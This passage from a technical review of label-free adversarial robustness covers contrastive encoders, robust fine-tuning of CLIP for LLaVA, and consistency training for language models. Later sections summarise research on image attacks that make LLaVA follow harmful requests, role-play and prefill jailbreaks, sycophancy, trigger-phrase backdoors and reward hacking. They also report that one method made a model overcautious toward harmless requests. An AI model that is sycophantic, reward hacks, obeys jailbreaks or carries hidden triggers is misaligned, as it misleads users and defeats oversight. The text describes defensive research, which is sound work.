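| AdvCL | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 80.2% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 0.45 |

PGD overestimates the robustness of encoders trained without labels more than that of the supervised encoder. Replacing it with AutoAttack lowers accuracy under attack by about 2 points for the supervised encoder, 8 for AdvCL and 9 for DeACL. AdvCL's lead over the supervised encoder falls from six points to almost zero, and DeACL's falls from ten points to three.

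### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Researchers use three main protocols to turn a trained encoder into a classifier that they can attack:

- **An ordinary probe** trains only a linear layer, on clean labelled images.
- **An adversarially trained probe** also trains only the linear layer, but on images attacked with their labels.
- **Adversarial full fine-tuning** updates the encoder as well, on attacked labelled images.

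Fan and colleagues report results for all three protocols. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Protocol | Supervised | RoCL | ACL | AdvCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 44.4% | 39.5% | 42.9% | 50.5% |
| Adversarially trained probe | 46.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 49.9% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

RoCL does worse than supervised training with either probe but better after full fine-tuning. The ranking can also reverse when the two encoders are evaluated under different protocols. Kim and colleagues gave only RoCL an adversarially trained probe and concluded that it beat supervised adversarial training, 47.7% to 44.5%. When Fan and colleagues gave both encoders such a probe, the supervised one scored almost four points higher. RoCL also scored lower in Kim and colleagues' own tests with the larger ResNet-50, at 45.3% against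 46.8% for supervised training.

DeACL's advantage depends on the same kind of choice. It scores 45.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for the supervised encoder with an ordinary probe. But that probe makes the supervised network less robust because it replaces a last layer that was adversarially trained with the rest of the network. Adversarially trained end to end, the supervised network scores 46.2%, about one point more than DeACL.

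An adversarially trained probe can improve a robust encoder, but it can't make a non-robust one robust. ACL with its clean normalisation set stayed at 0.3% robust accuracy even with such a probe. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, likewise found 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they used one on an ordinarily trained network.

The ordinary probe seems more sensitive to details of the set-up than the adversarially trained one. For ACL, Jiang and colleagues measured 30.3% with an ordinary probe, while Fan and colleagues measured 42.9%. With an adversarially trained probe, the two groups measured 44.2% and 45.4%, respectively.

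Adversarial full fine-tuning hides most of the differences between encoders. Under AutoAttack, DeACL leads RoCL by at least 17 points with an ordinary probe, but by only 2.5 points (50.4% against 47.9%) after adversarial fine-tuning. Addepalli and colleagues avoid this protocol in their main comparisons because it changes the encoder so much. Full fine-tuning on clean images is not an alternative, because it destroyed the robustness of an adversarially trained network in their tests.

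### Where the labels come back

RoCL, ACL and the two-stage method train their encoders strictly without class labels. AdvCL does too if the encoder that forms its clusters was trained without labels, as in its main version. The clusters' benefit did not depend on labels. Accuracy under PGD was 50.2% when a supervised ImageNet encoder was used to sort CIFAR-10 into ten clusters, and 50.1% with a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

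The reported accuracies still depend on labels, because training a probe requires them. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the probe has about 5,000 parameters to fit, while the encoder's 11 million weights stay fixed. The claim that an encoder reached 45% robust accuracy "without labels" therefore means only that the encoder's weights were trained without them.

Adversarial full fine-tuning uses labels to update even the encoder's weights, so it amounts to supervised adversarial training from a better starting point. Its results support only the narrower claim that label-free training makes a good first stage. Jiang and colleagues found that a network pre-trained with ACL reached 47.4% robust accuracy after one pass of fine-tuning, while a network with random starting weights needed 74 more passes to reach the same accuracy.

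Labels can also enter through the choice of settings. In the second stage of DeACL, changing only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.8% to 45.3%. The developers found the best value by training a probe with labels. Someone without labels would have to reuse settings from another dataset or rely on one of the label-free scores.

ACL pre-training is most useful when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues added it to the semi-supervised method of Uesato and colleagues and kept either 10% or 1% of CIFAR-10's labels.

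| Labels kept | Pre-training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 70.8% | 50.4% |
| 10% | ACL | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| 1% | None | 41.9% | 30.5% |
| 1% | ACL | 75.7% | 50.7% |

With 1% of the labels, 86.7% of the pre-trained network's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 37.7% without pre-training. The encoder had already grouped the images well, so a few hundred labels were enough to name most of the groups. These robust accuracies were measured with PGD alone and might be lower under AutoAttack.

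### Has the gap to supervised training closed?

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training an encoder without labels now gives about the same robustness as standard supervised adversarial training. DynACL++ reached 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and DeACL reached 46.3% when MoCo v2 replaced SimCLR in its first stage, compared with 46.2% for supervised training. According to Addepalli and colleagues, DeACL's second stage takes about as much computation as supervised adversarial training. The extra computation is therefore for training one ordinary encoder in the first stage, which the developer may be able to download instead.

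Larger networks were harder for the two-stage approach. Addepalli and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, using GAMA, a stronger attack than 20-step PGD. The approach reached 50.7% accuracy on clean images and 24.6% under attack, compared with 59.9% and 25.9% for supervised training with TRADES, so most of the gap was in clean accuracy.

They attribute it to a mismatch between the two encoders. The first learned to recognise different views of one image, and forcing the second to copy its embeddings exactly passes on features that classification doesn't need. They therefore add a projector, a small network on top of the second encoder, and train the projector's output to match the target while keeping the encoder's own features stable. The projector raised clean accuracy to 57.5% but left robust accuracy slightly lower, at 24.1%. The full method, ProFeAT, also changes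 the attack and heavily distorts only the images given to the second encoder. They report that it beats TRADES on larger networks and improves on earlier label-free methods by 3.5 to 8 points in clean accuracy and about 3 points in robust accuracy.

Pre-training with ACL also helped the larger network less. When followed by adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points for a ResNet-18 but only 1.3 points for a WideResNet-34-10.

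More recent assessments are less favourable than the ProFeAT results. Çağatan and colleagues (2025) say self-supervised adversarial training still does not match supervised methods. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), existing defences still reduce generalization when they improve robustness.

Supervised training has also improved. The best supervised result on CIFAR-10 described in the previous section is 75% under AutoAttack, nearly 30 points above DynACL++. Labels alone may not explain this gap, because the supervised result also relied on a far larger network and a huge supply of generated images. Large transformers and generated images are also compatible with label-free training.

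Almost all the direct comparisons use CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel images. Fan and colleagues also transferred encoders from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another ten-class dataset. With an ordinary probe, AdvCL had 25.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and the supervised encoder had 22.3%. AdvCL's small advantage remained, but both scores were low.

*Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023) applied ACL to ImageNet by training on a selected part of the data. But on larger images, the label-dependent tests described earlier do not show that the gap has closed. The most robust version of UniTok kept only about half as much accuracy on ImageNet as a supervised convolutional network trained without generated images. The networks differ, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

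## Can an existing foundation model be made robust without labels?

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers build other systems on. CLIP is one, and many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image encoder. Training such a model from scratch to resist attacks would cost more than most developers can afford, so they fine-tune the pretrained encoder on attacked images.

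Fine-tuning an existing encoder for robustness has to preserve its embeddings of clean images, because other models may already use them. LLaVA, for example, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model that depends on CLIP's embeddings, so a fine-tuned encoder that embeds images differently would harm LLaVA even without an attack. The encoders in the previous section were trained from scratch and could embed images in any useful way, because a probe would be trained on their embeddings afterward.

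### TeCoA: adversarial training with class names

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses ImageNet's labels. Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of an image and $\psi(t_k)$ for the embedding of a text such as "A photo of a dog" that names class $k$. CLIP's score for the class is $s_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$. TeCoA keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to solve

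$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{s_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x_i+\delta)}}$$

This is standard adversarial training, with the 1,000 text embeddings serving as the classifier's last layer.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which this training damages the embedding for other uses. One is that the loss depends on the embedding only through its similarity to a fixed set of texts, the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so training can distort its relation to any other text without raising the loss. The large CLIP encoder used in LLaVA (ViT-L/14) correctly classifies 77.9% of images in a dataset of car models before TeCoA training at 4/255, and 37.9% after it.

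The other distortion comes from cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every text, so training can stretch one image's embedding and shrink another's without changing the loss. LLaVA's language model receives the embedding at its full length, so these changes affect it. Retraining the layer that connects the encoder to the language model could correct the lengths, but the distortion caused by the fixed texts has no easy remedy.

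### FARE: staying close to the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, $\phi_0$, and trains the new one to solve

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x_i+\delta) - \phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

In FARE, the attack moves an image's embedding away from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training moves it back. DeACL, the two-stage method in the previous section, also used a frozen encoder's embeddings as targets, but FARE starts from the frozen encoder's weights and matches the target embedding's length as well as its direction.

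FARE has no separate loss term for clean images and doesn't strictly need one. Since $\delta = 0$ is a permitted perturbation, the loss is at least the squared distance the clean embedding has moved.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small movement also preserves the similarity between an image and any text $t$:

$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|$$

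The factor of 2 arises because moving an embedding by a distance $r$ can change its direction, and rescaling it to length 1 can add a second error of the same size. Each error is at most $r$ divided by the embedding's original length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

The proof works for any two vectors, so $\phi(x+\delta)$, the embedding of an attacked image, can replace $\phi(x)$. However, as with the earlier bound on a probe's score, the guarantee requires the largest possible movement, which PGD can't supply. A change of 0.1 may also be enough to alter a prediction. The bound therefore explains why the method should work, but it doesn't certify any particular encoder.

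Both methods took two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image. FARE needed about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. It could have used any images, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

### What happens inside LLaVA?

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders by putting them into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, a similar system with a different language model, without retraining anything else. The scores below are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The attacks targeted the whole system and used the reference captions and answers as labels.

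| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images, where LLaVA scored about ten points higher with FARE. Under attack, FARE's lead was small, and on OpenFlamingo the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 did better than its FARE counterpart.

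The averages combine CIDEr, a captioning score that can exceed 100, with percentages of correct answers, so captioning dominates them. With encoders trained at 4/255, FARE leads TeCoA by 2.3 points in LLaVA under attack, and most of that lead comes from captioning. On the VQAv2 question-answering dataset, TeCoA was slightly ahead, at 31.7% against 30.5%.

Both methods protected LLaVA against attacks that make it output a sentence the attacker chose, such as one with a link to a malicious website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP and never with the encoders trained at 4/255. No successes in 150 attempts per encoder still allows a true success rate of up to about 2%.

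Attackers can also alter a picture to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. When they could change each pixel by up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 such requests using the original CLIP, 15 using FARE and 14 using TeCoA. It complied with 12 to 14 even when the picture was unaltered, and making the image encoder more robust can't prevent that.

### Zero-shot classification

The same encoders also work as zero-shot classifiers. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and on 13 datasets that neither method trained on. The attack budget is 4/255, as in training.

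| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, training with labels added 11 points of robust accuracy. On the other datasets, FARE was clearly better on clean images, but its half-point lead under attack comes almost entirely from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with only two classes. FARE scored 50.0% on PCAM's clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is what an encoder would score by giving nearly every image the same answer. TeCoA also scored 50.0% on the clean images but fell to 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, the averages under attack are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, so the two were about equally robust on unfamiliar classes. FARE has a real lead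 at the smaller test budget of 2/255, where it averaged 45.9% over all 13 datasets and TeCoA averaged 42.3%.

Preserving CLIP's embeddings on ImageNet photographs also doesn't preserve them on every other kind of image. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the original CLIP classified 62.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 18.3% for FARE and 22.5% for TeCoA.

### LORE: a limit on how far clean embeddings may move

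*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that FARE can be unstable early in training. Accuracy on clean images dropped sharply in the first steps, especially with training budgets of 8/255 and 10/255, and didn't fully recover. FARE's loss allows this because it keeps clean embeddings in place only when it is low. While the attacks are still moving embeddings a long way, the clean ones can drift almost as far without raising the loss.

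An obvious remedy is to add a penalty on clean movement, $\lambda\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried a range of weights and found that each gain in robustness cost a lot of clean accuracy. LORE instead sets a limit for every image:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, an embedding of length 10 may move by at most $\sqrt{0.1}\times 10$, or about 3.2.

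A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit like this into a price for exceeding it. LORE solves

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda(x)\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

Each batch of images goes through three steps:

1. Run PGD to find perturbations that move the embeddings away from their original positions.
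2. Update the encoder several times to reduce the whole expression, at the current prices.
3. Update the prices once, raising $\lambda(x)$ where the clean embedding has moved too far and lowering it where there is room to spare.

A small two-layer network computes $\lambda(x)$ from the original embedding, so $\lambda$ can differ between images. This worked much better than using a single $\lambda$ for all images.

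Substituting the limit into FARE's bound shows that the similarity between a clean image and any text changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.63 when $\rho = 0.1$. The geometry of the two vectors gives a tighter bound of 0.32, but even that is larger than many of CLIP's image-text similarities, so the case for LORE depends on its measured accuracy.

Khodabandeh and colleagues measured large gains over FARE, but FARE performed much better in another group's tests. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrained FARE and TeCoA on an encoder of the same size in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*. The table compares the two groups' results for CLIP ViT-B/32, trained and attacked at 4/255.

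| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE (Khodabandeh and colleagues) | 42.6% | 10.7% | 44.7% | 18.2% |
| LORE (Khodabandeh and colleagues) | 50.1% | 17.8% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| FARE (Nguyen and colleagues) | 52.7% | 19.1% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| TeCoA (Nguyen and colleagues) | 57.8% | 28.6% | 40.7% | 23.0% |

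The retrained FARE beat LORE on three of the four measures, even though Nguyen and colleagues used all of AutoAttack and Khodabandeh and colleagues used only its first two attacks. This suggests that much of LORE's gain on CLIP came from comparing it with a weak baseline. It doesn't show that FARE is the better method, because the two groups' training settings differed and their class texts may have too.

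LORE's results on DINOv2, which has no text encoder, suggest a clearer benefit when the training perturbations are large. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained the ViT-B version at 8/255 and measured ImageNet accuracy with a fixed classification head. FARE reached 69.4% on clean images and 16.0% under attack at 8/255, while LORE reached 80.5% and 21.8%. For the smaller ViT-S trained at 4/255, LORE had higher clean accuracy than FARE (77.3% against 69.2%) but almost the same robust accuracy at 4/255 (30.3% against 30.7%). These comparisons also depend on how well the group tuned FARE.

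### Label-free fine-tuning in 2026

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used FARE's loss to make the discrete image tokenizers described earlier more robust. They trained only the tokenizer's encoder, for one pass through ImageNet, and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. A tokenizer can tolerate small changes in an embedding because the embedding usually keeps the same code.

They tested the tokenizer in FuseLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, on two classification and two retrieval datasets. Attacks on the whole model at 4/255 reduced the original model's average accuracy from 77.3% to 0.6%. With a tokenizer trained at 8/255, the model scored 72.2% on clean inputs and 38.3% under attack. Robustness improved on both classification and retrieval, although the training used no text or retrieval examples.

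Other recent work uses text or labels again. Nguyen and colleagues train a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder side by side, each with an extra loss that pulls its clean outputs towards the other's. A running average of the two encoders' weights becomes the final encoder, CARE. On ViT-L/14, trained and attacked at 4/255, CARE kept 47.1% accuracy on ImageNet, more than either TeCoA or FARE. It kept 34.5% on the 13 other datasets, and its lead over FARE on those datasets was 3.5 points with PCAM left out.

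Labels therefore seem to help even with classes they don't cover, provided that training also keeps the embedding from shifting much. But CARE also trains two encoders and averages their weights, which may account for part of the gain. The benefit was small in LLaVA, where CARE averaged 64.6 on clean images and 27.4 under attack across the same four tasks, compared with FARE's 65.0 and 26.3.

Captions can be used instead of class labels. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that FARE gives limited protection because the strongest attacks on large vision language models target the match between image and text. They keep FARE's distance term and add a contrastive loss that pulls the attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch.

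FARE's bound weakens this argument, since an embedding that barely moves keeps nearly the same similarity to every text. The problem must be that training doesn't keep attacked embeddings close enough to the original ones. If some movement is unavoidable, we can use a caption to identify which movements matter most.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images and their texts, using the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP's original training. In a control experiment, that loss gave no improvement when the texts were ImageNet class names, so the benefit came from the web images and their texts, not from the form of the loss. Like CLIP's original training, both caption-based methods need human descriptions but no class labels.

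All these methods protect only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder, but trains it separately from the image encoder and does not test attacks that alter the image and text together.

### Defences that add encoders or alter the image

A developer who downloads a public encoder may also face universal perturbations that an attacker has computed on the same encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* cites an earlier defence that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

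The paper's own defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders trained with different self-supervised methods, which the developer then fine-tunes on attacked images. The third is trained only on the developer's clean images. Each encoder has its own classification head, and the final decision depends on how confident each head is. The third encoder's head should be most confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked images.

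ZePAD needs class labels for fine-tuning. Its loss combines two terms. The first is a classification loss on the attacked images, which uses the labels, and the second keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between the clean ones.

The paper reports gains in robust accuracy of up to 73.9 points. With encoders originally trained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (93.3% to 93.6%) or STL-10 (82.6% to 82.5%), and rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on SVHN's house numbers. The rise on SVHN probably has little to do with robustness, because ZePAD adds an encoder trained on house numbers. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.8 points for individual encoders, so "zero sacrifice" is true only on average.

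ZePAD's threat model covers attackers who know the public encoder. An attacker who knew the whole defence could search for perturbations that make the clean encoder confidently wrong, and this would be a harder test.

Some developers can't retrain the encoder because the rest of the system depends on its exact embeddings. *Dithering Defense* (2026) changes the image before it reaches the encoder. It rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. This needs no labels or training. Rounding also causes gradient masking, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a fair test has to use an attack that gets around the masking.

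### Consistency training for language models

Language models have a similar problem. A model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play, which is a form of jailbreak. It may also answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it, which is called sycophancy.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures to ignore irrelevant text. They pair each clean prompt $p$ with a wrapped version $p'$ that adds role-play or a user's opinion. They then train the model to behave on $p'$ as it does on $p$, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

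They compare two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method, has the model answer the clean prompt and then fine-tunes it to give that answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT), their own method, matches the model's internal activations $h$ over layers $l$ and token positions $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p)\big\|^2$$

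Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, which stay fixed, and the average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The loss is close to FARE's, with a wrapper in place of the pixel perturbation. The main difference is that consistency training has no inner maximum. It takes wrappers from a prepared collection instead of searching for the worst one against the current weights. Good results therefore show resistance to similar wrappers, but are weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

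On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. BCT also made the model too cautious. It answered 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well.

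*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied consistency training to four more problems. One was the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's". BCT completely removed the effect of these attacks in the paper's tests. Another was the distressed language that some models produce when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT almost eliminated it, but ACT and two other methods that match internal states made it worse than before training.

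### What if the original model is wrong?

Every method that uses the original model's output as a target preserves that model's errors along with its correct outputs. If CLIP places a photograph of a heron near the text "crane", FARE trains the new encoder to keep it there for every perturbation within the budget. A test without labels would count this stable error as a success.

For CLIP, these errors aren't yet the main limit on robustness. As with pseudo-labels, the original model's clean accuracy is roughly the highest robust accuracy the new model can reach, and CLIP's 74.9% on ImageNet is more than twice FARE's robust accuracy of 33.3%. The errors already limit accuracy on clean images. With training at 2/255, TeCoA reached 80.2%, above the original CLIP, because the labels corrected some of CLIP's mistakes, while FARE reached 74.2%. LORE's constraint ties the new encoder even more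 closely to the original, and Khodabandeh and colleagues list LORE's dependence on a good original model among its limitations.

In language models, the inherited error may be harmful behaviour. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, so for their jailbreak experiments they kept only prompts where the model refused the plain request but answered it when it was wrapped in a jailbreak.

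To test what happens when a model already misbehaves, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then applied consistency training. For example, they made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic exchanges in which the user was always right, and these models then confirmed wrong answers too. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models misbehaved for two of the faults.

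| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, and BCT did so in about two-thirds. Africa and Mani point out that the sycophantic models often showed the same fault when answering clean prompts, so training copied it. That explains why their result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered clean prompts well.

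The same explanation doesn't account for the fall in reward hacking. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle and takes many forms, whereas sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. When they gave a small and a large model the same prompts, the difference between the models' answers was about ten times larger for reward hacking. Training a model to be consistent may weaken behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthen behaviour that is already regular. They didn't fully establish the cause, and all the faults were artificial.

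Consistency training is better justified when the clean behaviour is known to be good. Gautam and colleagues studied models that misbehave only when the prompt contains a phrase from their training. BCT used the models' good answers to prompts without the phrase as targets for prompts with it, and misbehaviour fell to almost zero.

In most other cases, somebody has to check the targets first. Irpan and colleagues' filter requires judging which requests are harmful and whether the model refused them. That judgement is a kind of label, though it takes less work than writing an answer to every prompt.

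## Can adversarial examples make an unsupervised model better at its own task?

The methods described so far train models to resist attacks, and many reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. Adversarial examples can also serve as data augmentation, which means extra training examples made from existing ones to improve results on ordinary data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) added at most one adversarial example per training input for neural networks, and performance on clean test data rose by about one percentage point. In *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried this with models trained without labels, using a reversed version of the usual definition of an adversarial example.

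### The reversed definition

An ordinary attack looks for an input that resembles the original but on which the model does worse. Hsu and colleagues look for an input that is as unlike the original as possible but on which the model's loss is no higher. For an autoencoder $\Phi$, the condition is

$$\|x - \Phi(x+\delta)\|_2 \le \|x - \Phi(x)\|_2$$

Both sides measure the distance to the original image $x$, so the autoencoder must reconstruct $x$ from the altered image at least as well as from $x$ itself.

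Suppose an autoencoder keeps the first of two numbers and replaces the second with zero. It turns (1, 0.2) into (1, 0), an error of 0.2. It also turns (1, 5) into (1, 0), which is still 0.2 from the original input (1, 0.2), so (1, 5) meets the condition. The reversed attack looks for large changes that the autoencoder ignores, unlike the attacks on autoencoders described earlier, which look for small changes that spoil the output.

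An autoencoder should ignore a change in the second number if that number is only noise, and people train denoising autoencoders to do this. If the number carries real detail, ignoring it is a fault, because the autoencoder then treats different inputs as if they were the same. The classifiers made a similar mistake when they gave the same answer after Tramèr and colleagues had changed the digit.

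The condition is easy to meet. Hsu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and between 58% and almost 100% of the results met it, depending on the autoencoder and dataset. So the method has to rely mostly on the search for dissimilarity.

Hsu and colleagues expect the examples to help because they are "on-manifold", meaning that they belong to the small set of realistic inputs. They take the argument from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), which found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this set, while realistic ones expose generalisation errors and are useful for training. But Stutz and colleagues kept their examples realistic by altering the latent code of a generative model, with a separate model for each class. Hsu and colleagues require only a low loss, which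 doesn't guarantee realism. For example, if the second number in real data never exceeds 1, the input (1, 5) is unrealistic but still meets the loss requirement.

### A similarity score for one image

Hsu and colleagues measure similarity by mutual information, which is how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. Computing it exactly requires the probability distributions, which nobody knows for images. *MINE* (2018) estimates it with a neural network $T$ that gives a score to each pair $(x, z)$:

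$$\max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[T(x,z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big]$$

The network learns to give high scores to values that occurred together and low scores to values paired at random. If $x$ and $z$ are unrelated, the network can't distinguish the two kinds of pair, so the result is zero.

This needs many pairs, but an attack on a single image has only one, the original and its altered version. Hsu and colleagues make more pairs either by multiplying both images by the same random matrices or by running both through the model's first convolutional layer, where each filter produces one feature map per image. The two maps from the same filter form a true pair, and shuffling the altered image's maps gives the random pairs. They use the convolutional method where they can, and it gave 96 pairs with their CIFAR-10 classifier.

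Mutual information is hard to estimate from so few samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a method which reliably gives a lower bound for every distribution can almost never report more than

$$2\ln N + 5$$

from $N$ samples. With 96 samples the limit is 14.1. In their experiments with classifiers, Hsu and colleagues report average values of 17.1 on CIFAR-10 and 51.3 on MNIST. A guaranteed value of 51.3 would take about ten billion samples.

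The formula for *MINE* can produce such values. If the network memorises the true pairs and scores each of them 50 and every shuffled pair in the sample zero, the estimate is 50, whatever the real mutual information is. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Newer estimators are also inaccurate with small samples. In a test in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), where the true value was 4 bits, the best version of one recent method gave 3.5 bits from 16,384 samples but only 1.1 from 256.

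Treating the number as a learned similarity score is therefore safer than treating it as an amount of information. An attack needs only a score that falls as the images become less alike. To test whether this score is better than simpler ones, Hsu and colleagues made adversarial examples with each score and retrained a convolutional autoencoder on each set. The table gives the reconstruction error on test images.

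| Similarity score | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No added examples | 0.00294 | 0.00128 |
| Mutual information estimate | 0.00256 | 0.00095 |
| Euclidean distance between feature maps | 0.00298 | 0.00096 |
| Cosine distance between feature maps | 0.00295 | 0.00100 |
| Feature scattering | 0.00268 | 0.00100 |

The mutual information estimate was clearly better than the plain distances on MNIST, but on SVHN Euclidean distance did just as well.

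### The search and its guarantee

The full problem is to choose $\delta$ to

$$\text{minimise } I_\Theta(x, x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) \le 0,$$

where $I_\Theta$ is the estimate and $f$ is the altered image's loss minus the original's, with an optional safety margin. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A perturbation budget is possible too, but Hsu and colleagues advise setting it to 1, which lets any pixel take any value.

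A simple way to handle the condition is to add a penalty for breaking it, with a fixed weight $c$. If $c$ is too small, the search returns images that break the condition, and if it is too large, they barely differ from the original. People usually try several weights and keep the best result. Hsu and colleagues instead adjust the weight during the search, much as LORE adjusts its price for moving a clean embedding:

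$$\min_\delta \max_{c \ge 0}\; c\cdot\max\{f(x+\delta),0\} + I_\Theta(x,x+\delta)$$

Each step has three parts:

1. Move $\delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the whole expression, then clip it to the permitted range.
2. Shrink $c$ slightly and add a tenth of the amount by which the condition is broken.
3. If the image meets the condition and is the least similar one so far, save it.

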